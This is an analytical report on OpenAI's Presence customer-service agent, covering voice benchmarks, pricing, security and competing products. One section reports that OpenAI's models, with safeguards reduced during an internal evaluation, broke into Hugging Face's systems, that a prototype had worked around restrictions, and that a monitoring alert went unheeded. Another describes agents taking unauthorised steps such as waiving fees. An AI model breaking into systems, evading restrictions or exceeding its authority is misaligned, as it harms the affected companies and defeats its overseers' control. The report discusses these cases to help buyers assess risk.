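All the results so far come from text conversations, but OpenAI's figures and all three customers' plans involve voice. Sierra's *τ-voice* reuses 278 tasks from the text tests for voice agents, with the same policies and scoring. It adds street noise, different accents, phone-quality sound and callers who interrupt. An agent that mishears a name can fail the identity check and never recover, even if it knows the refund policy well.

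The best score for a voice model on Sierra's test rose from 30% in August 2025, with OpenAI's gpt-realtime, to 67% in April 2026, with a model from xAI. The leading text models scored about 85% on the same tasks. The gap has probably narrowed since then. OpenAI released a newer voice model to developers in September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). The test covers only English and uses synthetic voices, so it can't show how an agent would cope with BBVA's customers in Mexico.

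These scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 75% because the tasks differ, and real callers may ask easier questions than the test designers chose. The tests also measure models in a standard setup, without the procedures and guardrails that engineers build for a Presence customer. These could raise the success rate considerably, but OpenAI hasn't published a tau-bench score for a Presence agent.

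A customer such as IAG could produce much better evidence without waiting for OpenAI. Before launch, an outside evaluator could run 200 staged claims through the agent four times each, in a copy of the insurer's systems, and publish the average success rate and the Pass^4. After launch, the insurer could send a random share of callers straight to staff and compare them with callers who reached the agent. The comparison would need to count wrong decisions and repeat calls within a week, and include callers who hung up.

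## July and August 2026: the reading that OpenAI is selling trust

Until a customer publishes tests of that kind, a company considering Presence has to rely heavily on OpenAI's assurances. Soon after the launch, some trade writers concluded that these assurances were much of what OpenAI was selling.

CXM, which covers customer experience, gave the clearest version of this reading. It pointed out that none of the parts was new, since every serious vendor already talked about guardrails, simulations and handoffs to people. It suggested that OpenAI differed by making these parts the product, when they had previously been secondary to the model.

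OpenAI's own wording supports this reading. In its launch post, OpenAI promised "trusted AI agents" and described Presence as built for trust before, during and after launch. On the product page, OpenAI advertises "Trust built into every deployment".

Others agreed that OpenAI was selling trust but doubted that it had earned any. Fagan wrote that OpenAI was asking companies to let its agents into their billing, claims and IT queues one day after admitting to a serious security incident. State of AI's *OpenAI Just Shipped Your Startup. As a Feature* (2026) asked whether "the trust story survives contact" and argued that a company selling governance also makes a promise about its own security.

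The phrase "trust as a product" is older than Presence. *Tech Trends*, a personal blog, used it about AI services in general, in a post advising providers on their plans for the first quarter of 2026. The post predicted that the year's winners would be companies that had "successfully productized trust". CXM came close to the phrase in July but didn't use it.

### Cheaper models and customers who might leave

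The argument for this reading is that as models become cheaper and more alike, vendors earn less from selling access to them. But because buyers worry about what agents might do inside their systems, vendors can charge for control over agents and for assurance that they will behave.

State of AI cites estimates that token prices dropped by between 94.5% and 99.7% over three years. A model as capable as GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and less than $1 by this year. Newer models cost more, but they have also become cheaper. OpenAI's November rate for workspace agents on GPT-5.6 was $4 per million input tokens under some contracts, about 87% below $30. The saving on a finished task is probably smaller, because an agent checking records and calling tools uses many more tokens than a chatbot answering one question.

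It's less clear that the models have become interchangeable. EMARKETER pointed to Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which beat models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. State of AI reported that open models were within a few points of the best closed ones, but that the gap had roughly stopped shrinking.

Models with similar average scores can still differ in ways that matter a lot for one job. In the Japanese tests by Yano and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did almost equally well on retail tasks, but Claude failed far fewer telecom tasks. A phone company would have good reason to care which of the two its agent used.

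The evidence on switching is thin. *OpenAI推出OpenAI Presence，布局企业软件赛道* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported that more and more business customers were willing to move between AI suppliers, but gave no figures. *So This Is How AIs Attack* (Montenegro and Ashley, 2026), an analysis for Futurum, cited a survey of technology spending plans in which OpenAI's momentum among large companies had weakened for most of the past three years. That is consistent with switching, but customers may also have stayed with OpenAI while their spending levelled off.

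Some firms do avoid depending on one supplier. State of AI gives the example of Decagon, which builds its customer service agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, as well as its own.

EMARKETER and IT之家 explained Presence mainly as a way to get revenue that is harder to lose. The trust reading could also be true, because the tests and written policies that reassure a compliance officer also make it harder for customers to leave. But if OpenAI mainly wanted to sell control, it could offer Presence's guardrails and tests for agents that run on any company's models. Frontier manages other vendors' agents, but Presence uses OpenAI's models, so customers can't buy its controls without the models. Presence therefore fits the lock-in explanation somewhat better.

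### What buyers fear, and whom they might pay

The best-supported part of the argument is that buyers are worried about agent security. Futurum surveyed 933 cybersecurity decision-makers in the first half of 2026, and Montenegro and Ashley report that 57% were highly concerned about the security implications of agents in their organisations. Even with policies on AI use in place, 56% said they lacked the technical ability to detect or contain a compromised agent operating at machine speed.

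These are security specialists, who probably worry more than call centre managers would. Far more of the agent builders whom Pan and colleagues surveyed put technical performance first than put governance first. Presence could appeal to both groups, since "trusted" can mean that an agent won't open the wrong account or that it gets refunds right.

In the same Futurum survey, 54% of respondents were concerned that their software vendors were adding autonomous agents without enough visibility or control. These buyers may see a vendor like OpenAI as part of the problem, so their worry doesn't mean they will pay OpenAI for reassurance.

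Futurum also asked how respondents planned to spend on AI security. Of the 906 who ranked their priorities, 39% put the option of finding unapproved AI and checking how securely AI systems are set up in their top three, 38% put controlling agents' identities and privileges there, and 37% put filtering what goes into and out of models. Presence covers some of this by limiting what each agent can reach. But Montenegro and Ashley list many other sellers, including Microsoft, Okta and CrowdStrike, and a cautious buyer might prefer to get its controls from a company that doesn't also supply the agent.

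OpenAI hasn't published a price, so outsiders can't tell how much of it pays for control and how much for engineers or computing. They also can't tell whether OpenAI shares the cost when an agent fails. CXM noted that Salesforce had started charging for its Agentforce Help Agent only when the agent resolves an issue. Such pricing is better evidence of a vendor's confidence than calling an agent trusted, because the vendor loses income when the agent fails. But it also rewards the vendor for counting doubtful cases as resolved, and it doesn't repay a company for a refund sent to the wrong person. OpenAI may agree to similar terms in private, but it hasn't announced any.

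### The disclosure on the eve of the launch

On 21 July, the day before it launched Presence, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal evaluation its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main objection to OpenAI's trust pitch is that agents are hard to secure and supervise and can surprise the people running them. Fagan argued that the incident showed why these problems had made companies slow to take agents past pilots.

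OpenAI's explanation partly separates the incident from its products. It had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and one of the models was a research prototype it never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI hasn't said which models Presence uses, so a buyer can't assume that Presence runs on a different model. The safeguards around the model and the access it gets are a better reason to expect different behaviour.

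Montenegro and Ashley called the incident a containment failure of OpenAI's own making. They thought OpenAI was wrong to go ahead when it already knew that the prototype had worked around restrictions in other tests. They also thought OpenAI could recover, as the security company CrowdStrike did within a year after its faulty update broke millions of computer systems in July 2024. To recover, OpenAI would have to publish a full account of the causes and visibly tighten its testing.

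OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which met at least part of the first condition. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report also revealed that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. This lapse bears on Presence more directly than the break-in does, because Presence also depends on people responding well to warnings. A busy support team could dismiss an alert about odd refunds just as easily.

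### A contained laboratory and a narrow agent

Trusting OpenAI to contain its most capable models during dangerous tests is quite different from trusting a billing agent that can open one account and refund up to $50. A customer has almost no control over OpenAI's laboratory, but its own systems can limit what the billing agent does. If the billing software rejects any automatic refund above $50, a caller can't get $500 by persuading the model. The break-in is therefore weak evidence about how often a Presence agent would make a costly mistake.

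Roche (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Presence Amid AI Agent Safety Concerns*, even argued that the incident makes it more important to restrict which systems an agent can reach. This favours Presence's design, which restricts access by job. Her argument seems right, although a customer could apply the same restriction to any vendor's agent.

Narrow access doesn't remove the underlying problem. Montenegro and Ashley explain that an agent with a goal infers that each step falls within what its operator wanted, rather than asking permission, and often nothing checks that inference. An agent told to settle billing complaints might waive a late fee because this settles the complaint, even though nobody authorised it to waive fees. If the agent has no tool for changing fees, it can only promise the waiver, which is still a problem but one staff can correct.

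Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* lists four questions that Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, suggests asking about an agent: what untrusted content it takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause if misaligned, and what its owner can observe.

For the billing agent, everything a caller says is untrusted. The agent can refund $50, so one bad call does little damage. But if a trick for getting refunds spread online and worked 2,000 times, the company would lose $100,000. The company should limit the agent's total refunds per day as well as the amount per call. It would notice the unusual refunds in the agent's records only if somebody was monitoring them.

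OpenAI's conduct as an AI lab still matters to Presence customers in some ways. Calls and account details may pass through OpenAI's systems, so a weakness there could expose them even if the agent has few permissions. State of AI also mentions that the security firm Zenity reported a security flaw in OpenAI's workspace agents for businesses, and OpenAI then fixed it.

Forrester advises buyers to examine how an AI vendor runs risky evaluations and discloses incidents, and to plan for losing access to a model. If OpenAI had to withdraw a model suddenly after a safety problem, a Presence customer might have to put more staff on the phones or accept a replacement it hadn't tested.

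### What a buyer can check

The most useful evidence comes from records that the customer already controls. OpenAI can provide session records and a history of each agent's actions, depending on the deployment, according to its help article. The phone company could compare that history with its own billing system every night. If the agent's log contains 1,000 refunds and the billing system contains 1,012, staff can see the difference without trusting OpenAI, and they should find out why it exists. A buyer should make sure the contract includes the session records and action history, and the right to export them.

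Graders are harder to judge from outside because OpenAI supplies the agent, the graders that score it and Codex, which proposes the changes. State of AI, citing AI News, similarly complained that OpenAI had measured the phone-line figures against its own criteria. It added that serious buyers no longer took such numbers at face value and now ran their own comparisons.

A customer can test the graders as well as the agent. Suppose its staff mark 200 conversations without seeing the automatic scores. The graders passed 180 of them, but the staff find that the agent got nine of those wrong, so 5% of the passes are mistaken. At 100,000 conversations a month, with the same share passing, about 4,500 bad conversations would count as successes. With a sample this small, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. A company should check more conversations for requests where errors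 would do more harm.

OpenAI lists security standards on its page for Frontier, but its help article for Presence lists none and refers customers to the security documents for their own deployment. OpenAI's existing certificates may well cover Presence too, but a buyer should ask to see which services the auditors examined.

OpenAI also doesn't state on its public Presence pages who pays for an agent's errors. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly tells a policyholder that her policy doesn't cover a $20,000 repair, and she pays for it herself. The insurer would probably still owe her the money, and a discount on its next bill from OpenAI would cover little of it. The parties could also dispute who caused the error, because the insurer writes the policy, an integrator may build the connections and OpenAI supplies the model. A buyer can settle this in its contract, but outsiders can't know what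 terms OpenAI usually accepts. If OpenAI agreed to pay for wrong actions, that would be stronger evidence of reliability than anything it has published.

Kobsik raised a question about the EU AI Act in August. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any legal details on how Presence complies.

Under the Act, a company's duties depend on whether it provides or uses an AI system and on what the system is used for. An agent that resets passwords could fall under different rules from one that helps assess people for insurance. A buyer in Europe should therefore get OpenAI to state in writing which duties it accepts. Buyers in regulated industries most need that statement, and EMARKETER expects the first customers to come from those industries, where compliance and audit trails matter more than price.

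Even with a good contract, a buyer has to trust OpenAI on some things, such as whether its security staff would act on the next warning.

### Outside assessors, and whether they look at Presence

Since September, OpenAI has taken steps to let outsiders examine some of its safety work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for these assessments. The principles include giving OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

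Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

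The programme doesn't appear to cover Presence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* concerns the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of the first assessments as "models during training and internal use", which leaves out products that customers run. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would detect it. A good result might reassure a Presence buyer about the underlying models, but it wouldn't show whether an agent pays the right refund or its graders are accurate.

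A bank or insurer that wants an outside evaluation of its own Presence agent could still use Apollo's terms as a precedent and ask for the same conditions before it signs. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

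## December 2026: which offering suits which job, and what Presence adds

A company that is satisfied with OpenAI's controls still has to work out whether Presence is the right thing to buy. OpenAI advertises some jobs under two or three of its offerings, so their names aren't much help. The four compared as follows in early December 2026:

| | Frontier | Workspace agents | Deployment Company | Presence |
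|---|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI sells | A platform for running and governing many agents | A tool in ChatGPT for making shared agents | Engineers who design and build AI systems | A managed voice or chat agent for one defined job |
| Who builds the agent | The customer, OpenAI or another vendor | The customer's employees | The Deployment Company's engineers, with the customer's staff | OpenAI's engineers, a partner firm or both, with the customer |
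| Who uses it | Employees or customers, depending on the agent | Employees | Depends on the project (bank analysts, for example) | The company's customers or employees |
| Where it runs | The customer's machines or cloud, or OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's cloud, through ChatGPT and Slack | Depends on the project | Phone or chat; each contract settles the technical setup |
| Who tests it | The customer, with Frontier's evaluation tools and often OpenAI's help | The employee who built it, in a preview | The engineers, with the customer's experts | The engineers and the customer, with simulations, graders and acceptance tests |
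| How companies buy it | Through OpenAI's sales staff; no public price | With a ChatGPT plan for organisations, plus usage charges | By agreement for each project, or alongside Frontier | By agreement for each deployment; no public price |
| Status | On sale, but OpenAI hasn't announced the wider availability it promised in February | Generally available since May, though the product page still calls them a preview | Operating, with no published results of its own | Limited general availability, with no outside customer known to be live |

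The offerings overlap in procurement, for example. One workspace agent that OpenAI built for its own use researches a possible supplier, including its finances and any exposure to sanctions, and writes a report. A Presence agent can take the supplier through the forms and checks to approval. OpenAI also advertises Frontier for running the whole procurement process across a company's systems. A buyer who only wants the report doesn't need Presence or Frontier.

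### Four jobs and the offering that fits each

A workspace agent suits a **weekly sales report**. OpenAI's staff already have one that pulls data every Friday, makes charts, writes a summary and shares the report with the team. The readers are employees who know roughly what the numbers should be, and a bad report usually does little harm before somebody corrects it. A sales manager could test the agent by having it redo the past six weeks' reports and comparing them with the ones her staff made by hand.

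A typical run costs 20 cents to a dollar, so 52 reports a year would cost between $10 and $52. Producing the same report with Presence would require a contract and a team of engineers.

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for long tasks, can also produce a report on a schedule, as can the team tasks that Enterprise customers have had since September. If the manager is the only reader, ChatGPT Work is probably simpler. A shared agent or a team task makes more sense if colleagues need to edit the instructions or if the report must continue after she changes jobs.

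Presence is the closest fit for **an insurance claims phone line**, provided OpenAI accepts the insurer. OpenAI lists claims among Presence's uses, and the job needs live speech, an identity check, written rules and a quick handoff to a specialist. Workspace agents won't work here because they are inside the insurer's ChatGPT or Slack, which policyholders can't access.

Frontier could also handle customer support, which OpenAI advertises as one of its uses. The American insurer State Farm was one of Frontier's first adopters. But its digital chief, Joe Park, said in OpenAI's launch post that the aim was to give better tools to State Farm's employees and human insurance agents, which is a different job from answering policyholders' calls.

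An insurer that has voice engineers and already runs several agents on Frontier might build the phone agent there, so that it has one set of permissions and logs to manage. An insurer with neither would probably get a phone agent working sooner with Presence, although OpenAI hasn't published how long installation takes.

**Frontier suits companies that need to control agents from several vendors.** A manufacturer might use Salesforce's agent for sales, ServiceNow's for IT tickets and one its own programmers wrote for invoices. Of the four offerings, only Frontier is meant to give each of these agents its own identity and permissions and to log what it does, while Presence controls only Presence agents.

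The main alternatives, such as Microsoft's Agent 365, come from outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published in September, describes bringing specialist versions of dots, the company's always-on assistants, to Agent 365. OpenAI therefore seems to expect some customers to manage its agents with a competitor's software.

The manufacturer's choice should depend on which platform can control the agents it already has. It could test each platform on the agent that is hardest to connect, and check whether the platform can block a forbidden action or only record it afterwards.

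The Deployment Company is the best fit for **redesigning a whole department's process**. For example, an insurer might take an average of 12 days to pay a home claim, with nine of those days spent waiting for an assessor's visit. An agent that cuts the first phone call from 20 minutes to five would barely change the total. The insurer needs someone to examine the whole process and perhaps replace some visits with photographs.

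The Deployment Company's engineers begin with a diagnosis of that kind. OpenAI's engineers also help Presence customers choose a workflow, but the agent they then install handles conversations. It could collect the photographs from the policyholder, but it wouldn't decide how many assessors the insurer needs.

Frontier overlaps with the Deployment Company here. OpenAI advertises Frontier for "strategic projects" that involve several departments, and it pairs Frontier customers with the Deployment Company's engineers, who are supposed to leave behind methods that the customer's own team can extend. The insurer could therefore end up buying both. Frontier is worth adding if the new process will depend on many agents. If the insurer only needs a single system for judging damage from photographs, the engineers may be enough.

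### Where Presence stands beside workspace agents and Frontier

OpenAI describes Presence in its help article as a managed product, separate from workspace agents, for production workflows that need integrations, testing, guardrails, monitoring and help with deployment. Employees create, share and manage workspace agents within ChatGPT and Slack, but they can't create Presence agents there.

According to Kobsik, workspace agents are mostly for internal use, while Presence is for customer service and internal work in production. Audience is a good first test for choosing between them, since a job that involves outside customers rules out workspace agents. For internal jobs, a company may be able to use either.

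IT support is one of these. A workspace agent can check an employee's request for new software and file a ticket. A Presence agent on the help desk can also reset passwords and manage access to accounts, by phone if necessary. A firm with 200 employees would probably do well to use the workspace agent and leave resets to its IT staff. A firm with 50,000 employees in several time zones gets far more reset requests and more attempts by impostors, so it has more reason to pay for Presence's testing and controls.

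As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained how Presence relates to Frontier. The launch post, help article and product page for Presence don't mention Frontier, and OpenAI's Frontier page from November doesn't mention Presence.

Any account of the link is therefore an inference. The most plausible one is that a company can manage a Presence agent on Frontier alongside its other agents. In February, OpenAI said that Frontier would work with agents customers acquire from OpenAI, which include Presence agents. But this was a general promise, made more than five months before Presence came out.

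Presence and Frontier might also share software. Both have evaluation tools, permissions and logs, but this is weak evidence because most products for running agents have them too. BBVA piloted OpenAI's approach to Frontier and later became a "design partner" for Presence, meaning that it helps OpenAI shape the product. This overlap in customers shows little about how OpenAI built either product.

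钟 instead saw Presence as the Deployment Company's work turned into a product. The timing fits, since the company launched in May and Presence in July. But OpenAI's own engineers had been building systems inside customers' organizations for years before May, and OpenAI says Presence came from that longer experience.

When Frontier came out, OpenAI told VentureBeat that Frontier wouldn't replace the Agents SDK, AgentKit or the APIs. Buyers could use a similarly plain statement about Presence. In the meantime, a company that wants both Frontier and Presence should ask whether Frontier can suspend a Presence agent and show its actions next to those of other agents. If it can't, a security team that suspects a break-in would have to search two sets of logs and cut off access in two places.

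### What an eligible customer gains

Presence mainly adds a set of testing and control tools that OpenAI has already integrated, so the customer doesn't have to build them or buy them separately. Frontier also has evaluation tools and permissions, but OpenAI presents them as tools for all kinds of agents. A company would probably have to do more work on Frontier before it could test how an agent handles a phone call with an angry policyholder.

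Live voice is the clearest difference between Presence and the other three offerings. None of the others includes a phone agent as standard, though the Deployment Company's engineers could presumably build one.

The managed launch is most useful to a company that has never deployed a customer-facing agent. OpenAI also says its engineers and partners can help when a job goes beyond what the product supports. An insurer might need this help if its claims system is 30 years old and has no modern way to connect to other software. Such custom work could make Presence usable for more companies, but someone has to maintain it when the product changes, so the contract should specify who.

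In Presence's improvement loop, Codex drafts changes for staff to approve, which reduces the work of keeping an agent up to date. Frontier's evaluation tools are also meant to improve agents over time, but Presence has a more specific process and at least one published result, from OpenAI's own phone line.

These advantages should grow with the second and third agent, because teams can reuse much of what they set up for the first. An insurer whose agent already takes car claims could add one for home claims and keep the same identity check and the rule that injury cases go to a person. It would mostly need new policies and staged conversations. A company that wants only one agent has to recover the whole setup cost from a single job.

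### What Presence doesn't offer

A company needs OpenAI's approval to buy Presence. But OpenAI describes ChatGPT Business as self-serve, so a small team could sign up and have a workspace agent running the same day. State of AI expected a long queue for the engineers who install Presence. It predicted that if Presence still depended on them a year later, it would serve about 50 big-name customers.

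Presence also has no public price. A company can estimate the cost of a workspace agent from OpenAI's rate card without contacting OpenAI. With Presence, the company has to describe its workflow, systems and call volumes to OpenAI before it can find out whether the agent would save money.

Customers can't choose another vendor's models either. For many companies this won't matter, as long as the agent works. State of AI says it would matter to a company whose data must be processed in a particular country, or one whose compliance team insists on a choice of models.

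The first case may not rule Presence out, since OpenAI settles data handling separately for each deployment. The customer should ask both where the models run and where OpenAI stores the records, because these can differ. In the second case, Presence is the wrong product.

### Building on the API

A company with good software engineers could build its own phone agent on OpenAI's API, and OpenAI has made this easier since it launched Presence. On 10 September it released a voice model, GPT-Live-1, to developers. The model can listen and speak at the same time, so callers can interrupt it, and can pass harder reasoning and actions to other models and tools. OpenAI also offers developers custom voices and support for phone connections.

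This weakens the case for choosing Presence just for its voice. A company that uses the API must still build its own simulations and graders, connect its billing or claims system, arrange the handoff to staff and keep the logs. But it can use another vendor's model for part of the work, change the agent without asking anybody and see what each call costs. The API would be a poor choice for a company with two developers, but perhaps a good one for a bank that already has a team building voice software.

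Other software companies build on the API and sell the result. OpenAI's *Richpanel helps companies automate 50% of support in 30 days*, published on 23 November, describes a start-up that sells support agents. Richpanel uses two of OpenAI's stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, to equip its agents with tools and procedures, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna to talk to customers. It probably chose Luna for conversations because Luna is cheaper and the agents talk to customers all day, whereas their procedures are written only occasionally. On OpenAI's November rates for ChatGPT Work and Codex, Luna costs a hundredth as much per token as Astra, though API prices may differ.

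The 50% in the headline comes from a customer story and isn't comparable with the 75% on OpenAI's phone line, because the two companies' customers ask about different things. The story is better evidence about OpenAI's strategy. Four months after launching Presence, OpenAI was still promoting Richpanel, which sells a competing kind of agent, presumably because OpenAI earns money from Richpanel's use of its models.

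### Buying from Sierra, Decagon, Salesforce and others

Presence entered a crowded market, with more than 650 vendors selling conversational AI, according to Forrester's *The Tightrope Walkers*. Forrester rated 14 of them for the second quarter of 2026, before Presence came out, and found that all 14 gave customers a record of what the AI did and why. Some can store data on the customer's own premises.

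Most of the 14 also let a company decide how much of a conversation follows fixed steps and how much is left to the model. This helps an insurer that must read the same legal notice on every call. A buyer comparing vendors should ask OpenAI whether Presence can guarantee exact wording too.

Forrester saw "zero appetite" among buyers for fully autonomous agents, and reported that many organisations struggled to launch even a simple tool for answering common questions. That suggests demand for a managed launch, but also that many of the companies that most need help aren't yet ready for Presence, and OpenAI considers readiness when it chooses customers.

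Established software vendors have an advantage over OpenAI in connecting an agent to a company's data. State of AI pointed out that Salesforce, ServiceNow and Zendesk are closer to the "system of record", the software that holds a company's official data. If an online shop keeps customer histories in Zendesk, Zendesk's agent should need less integration work than one from OpenAI.

Some vendors also publish prices, and outsiders can estimate prices for others. 钟 puts Salesforce's Agentforce at about $2 a conversation, and cites a Gartner figure of $13.50 for an interaction handled by a person. At 100,000 conversations a month, Agentforce would cost $200,000 a month. If it passed a quarter of them to staff, those 25,000 would cost another $337,500.

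On these figures, raising the agent's resolution rate by five percentage points would save $67,500 a month, as much as cutting Salesforce's fee by a third. A buyer should therefore give more weight to the resolution rate than to the price per conversation, as long as the agent's answers are right. Presence could cost more per conversation and still be cheaper overall, but nobody outside OpenAI and its customers has the numbers to check this.

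Sierra and Decagon compete with Presence most directly, because customer service agents are their main business. State of AI, citing CB Insights, reported in August that Sierra had raised $1.585 billion over five funding rounds, so it can afford its own engineers. Decagon builds on models from several companies, which suits a compliance team that insists on a choice of models.

Both firms have also been OpenAI's Frontier partners since February. In principle, a company could run a Sierra agent on Frontier without buying Presence. The arrangement has been awkward since July, because whatever Sierra tells OpenAI about its customers' needs could help OpenAI improve a rival product.

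Sierra co-founder Bret Taylor also chairs OpenAI's board. State of AI noted this in August and cited Contrary Research, which argued that the relationship had helped Sierra's distribution. That benefit looks less secure now that the two companies compete for the same contracts. A director in Taylor's position would normally stay out of board decisions about a competing product such as Presence. A buyer would learn much more from testing both agents on its own cases than from Taylor's ties to the two companies.

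Other rivals depend on OpenAI as a supplier. According to 钟, Intercom's Fin uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Kustomer built its agents on OpenAI's. A company that buys from either may still be using OpenAI's models, but it gets different controls and a different firm to call when something breaks.

### ChatGPT Work, dots and Business Agents

ChatGPT Work came out in July, 13 days before Presence. According to OpenAI, it researches, works across connected apps and files, and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The user can follow its progress, change its direction and approve important actions. SiliconANGLE reported that it can automate tasks that take several hours. ChatGPT Work competes mainly with workspace agents, since both do office work for employees. It overlaps little with Presence, because it works for the person who gave it the task and doesn't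 answer a company's phone calls.

Dots followed on 29 September. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, a dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Its owner can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack, Teams or a voice call. The specialist dots for organisations could compete with workspace agents, and perhaps with Presence for some internal jobs. An ordinary dot is more likely to contact a Presence agent on its owner's behalf. OpenAI's examples include noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and starting a refund request once the owner approves. A company with a Presence agent on its billing line may therefore need rules for software callers, including how to confirm that the customer agreed to the request.

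Business Agents, which followed in November, partly overlap with Presence because both answer a company's customers. OpenAI promotes the service behind them to small businesses, most of which have little chance of getting Presence. Constantin reports that a Business Agent must identify itself as AI and get the user's explicit approval for purchases and for sharing personal data. The overlap is greatest before a sale. A clothing shop could use either product to tell a customer whether a coat is waterproof, and the choice would depend on whether the customer asks in ChatGPT or on the shop's own website or phone line. If the coat arrives torn, the shop needs an agent that can look up the order and issue a refund, which is work OpenAI designed Presence to do. OpenAI is also developing payments by agents with Visa, so Business Agents may take on more of the sale.
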